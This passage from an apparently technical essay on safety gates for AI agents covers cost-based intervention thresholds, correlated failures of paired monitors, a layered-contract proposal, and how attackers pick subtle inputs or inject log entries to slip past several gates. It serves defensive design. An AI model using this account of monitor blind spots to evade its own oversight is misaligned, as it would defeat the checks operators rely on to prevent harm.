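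Russinovich also notes that three earlier defences that intervene when a probe fires have no reported tests against attackers who target agents and know about the defence. If there is enough compute to run a token gate on every reply, doing so is safer. Otherwise, the operator can run it on a random sample of low-scoring messages to estimate how many attacks the screening misses.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

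Let $K_I$ be the cost of intervening and $K_V$ the cost of a violation. If the gate does nothing, the expected loss is $(1-C)K_V$. If an intervention always prevents the violation, the gate should intervene when this loss is greater than $K_I$, which means when

$$C < 1 - \frac{K_I}{K_V}.$$

If interrupting the owner costs 2 euros, the threshold is 0.9989 for a transfer of 1,840 euros and 0.9 for an email that might wrongly promise a 20-euro discount.

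If the intervention prevents only a share $s$ of violations, the threshold becomes $1 - K_I/(sK_V)$. With $s = 0.25$, the threshold for the email drops to 0.6, because an interruption that seldom helps is rarely worthwhile. This matters for value-filtered decoding, where redrawing a token often led to another unsafe reply. Asking the owner has a higher $K_I$ but may be worthwhile because it works more often.

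The formula also assumes that the gate has only one chance to act. Suppose an intervention has a loss of 1 and a violation a loss of 100, so the threshold is 0.99, and the compliance probability early in a reply is 0.98. Under the formula, the gate should intervene now, for a loss of 1. If it could wait for the complete reply and recognise violations without error, it would intervene only 2% of the time, for an average loss of 0.02. The formula therefore fits the last point at which an intervention can still prevent the harm, which for a bank transfer is just before the tool call runs.

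Small harms can also add up. Du and colleagues describe a malicious log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is permitted and does little harm, so a threshold based on the harm from one restart would allow them all, but together they keep the service offline. The harm estimate for each action should include what it adds to the harm from earlier ones.

High thresholds create another difficulty. If a model begins with a compliance probability of 0.99 and the threshold is also 0.99, the bound on false interventions is

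$$\frac{0.99}{0.01} \times \frac{0.01}{0.99} = 1.$$

The gate will therefore disturb at most 100% of safe replies, a bound that guarantees nothing. For the bound to be 10%, the model would have to start at about 0.999. In the earlier example with a risk score of 0.2, it starts at 0.92, which is already below the threshold. The firm would do better to ask the owner immediately than to filter every token.

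The actual rate of false interventions may still be low. If the first token determined whether a reply would be safe, the safety probability of every safe reply would go straight from 0.99 to 1, and the gate would interrupt none of them. Only a test on held-out safe replies can show the actual rate.

The threshold of 0.9989 is more precise than current estimates allow. The value filter's probe, for example, is too poorly calibrated for an operator to apply the formula directly. A more practical method is to pick the threshold with the lowest weighted total of errors on labelled examples. In the first section's table of 1,000 messages, if a missed scam counts five times as much as a blocked harmless message, the best threshold is 0.5, with a weighted total of 116, compared with 148 at a threshold of 0.1 and 160 at 0.9. If a missed scam counts ten times as much, the best threshold is 0.1. This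 method works with an uncalibrated score, but the examples need a realistic share of scams.

### When gates fail together

If two gates each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, together they miss 1%. The pair still misses 10% if both gates miss exactly the same attacks. The table also gives the false alarms, assuming each gate alone blocks 5% of harmless messages.

| Rule | Attacks missed if errors are independent | Possible range | False alarms if errors are independent | Possible range |
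|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block if either gate objects | 1% | 0% to 10% | 9.75% | 5% to 10% |
| Block only if both object | 19% | 10% to 20% | 0.25% | 0% to 5% |

Errors can be far from independent simply because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose 90% of attacks are crude and each gate misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are subtle and each gate misses 82%. Each gate then misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, the two gates together miss

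$$0.9 \times 0.02^2 + 0.1 \times 0.82^2 \approx 6.8\%.$$

The second gate misses 10% of all attacks but 68% of those that get past the first. In a test with 500 attacks, about 34 would get past both gates, compared with about five if the gates' misses were independent. An operator should therefore test the gates together on the same attacks.

A context score and a token gate could easily make the same mistakes. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 judged answers mostly by their prompts, and a compliance probe that did the same would work like a second context score. If one failed to flag a swindler's message, the other probably would too. A rule that checks the account number against a list pairs better with a context score because it does not depend on the wording.

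### The layered-contract proposal

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (May 2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single gate can make an agent safe, because the facts such a gate would need become available at different times. This is a position paper with no experiments.

Their example is a robot in a care home that has to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00. A user layer checks the plan against the instructions and the home's rules before the robot observes anything, and rejects visits during rest hours. An operational layer checks whether the robot is certified to act under current conditions, and blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way. A functional layer controls the robot as it moves, and stops it if a resident steps into the corridor.

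Each layer has a contract, which consists of an assumption and a guarantee. If the assumption is true, the guarantee holds with a stated probability. The user layer's guarantee supplies the operational layer's assumption, and the operational layer's guarantee supplies the functional layer's. The chain rule of probability then gives the chance that all three guarantees hold:

$$P(\text{safe}) = p_U \times p_{O|U} \times p_{F|OU}.$$

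Here $p_U$ is the probability that the user layer's guarantee holds, $p_{O|U}$ is the probability that the operational layer's guarantee holds if the user layer's does, and $p_{F|OU}$ is the probability that the functional layer's guarantee holds if both of the others do. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, the result is 0.857. The formula is exact and does not assume that the guarantees are independent.

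If the designer knows only how often each layer succeeds on its own, the chance that all three succeed is at least the sum of the three probabilities minus 2. For success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, this minimum is 0.77. Another formula adds the rate at which each pair of layers fails together, which gives 0.83 if the rate is 2% for each pair. Bensalem and colleagues call this a lower bound, although their exact calculation gives a slightly lower value, 0.826.

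The formula is actually an upper bound, because it counts as safe the runs in which all three layers fail. Adding only two of the three pairs gives a valid lower bound of 0.81. The illustrative numbers are also inconsistent, since the chain rule and the exact calculation should agree but give 0.857 and 0.826.

Each of the three layers covers a different danger, so a run is safe only if all three succeed. If each layer's failure rate stays the same, more overlap between their failures leaves more runs safe, because the failures fall in fewer runs. Overlap has the opposite effect when two gates screen for the same scam, because the second gate then catches less of what the first missed.

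Bensalem and colleagues describe several problems that stand in the way of using the proposal:

- Standard statistical methods assume independent observations, but each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it.
- The uncertainty in the overall probability grows with each added layer, and the designer has to estimate everything again after changing the model.
- Layers that use the same language model may fail together. Different models would help only partly, because they share much of their training data and read the same plan.
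- Guarantees should weaken gradually as conditions drift from those in the tests, but this requires a measure of how far apart two behaviours are, and nobody has a suitable one for language.
- No layer checks the messages that agents send to one another.

The contracts also don't measure whether the agent is useful. An agent that did nothing could satisfy all three.

### An attacker who studies every layer

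The chain rule is a mathematical identity, so it still holds during an attack, but the probabilities in it may be very different from those measured in ordinary use. Bensalem and colleagues say that they focus mainly on safety rather than security, and their success rate of 0.90 for the operational layer assumes that nobody is trying to defeat it. They cite a test in which language models without a dedicated monitor missed 12.24% of requests outside their permitted domain, and 70.72% when the requests were adversarial. If the operational layer failed that often, the whole system could be safe at most about 29% of the time, however good the other layers were.

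An attacker can also choose inputs on which several gates are weak. The two gates in the previous example together missed 6.8% of a mixture of crude and subtle attacks. If the attacker sent only subtle ones, the gates would miss 67%. Repeated attempts would further raise the attacker's chance of success.

To give a valid lower bound, the product must use the lowest value of each probability that an attacker could cause with any input, including inputs designed to pass the earlier layers. For a learned score, however, there is no general way to prove that this lowest value is much above zero, and average benchmark results don't help.

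A fixed rule can provide such a worst case within its scope. The firm should therefore check every transfer against its list of approved accounts, whatever the risk score, and use the score only to add restrictions. A low score could leave the token gate at its lenient threshold but could never authorise a payment.
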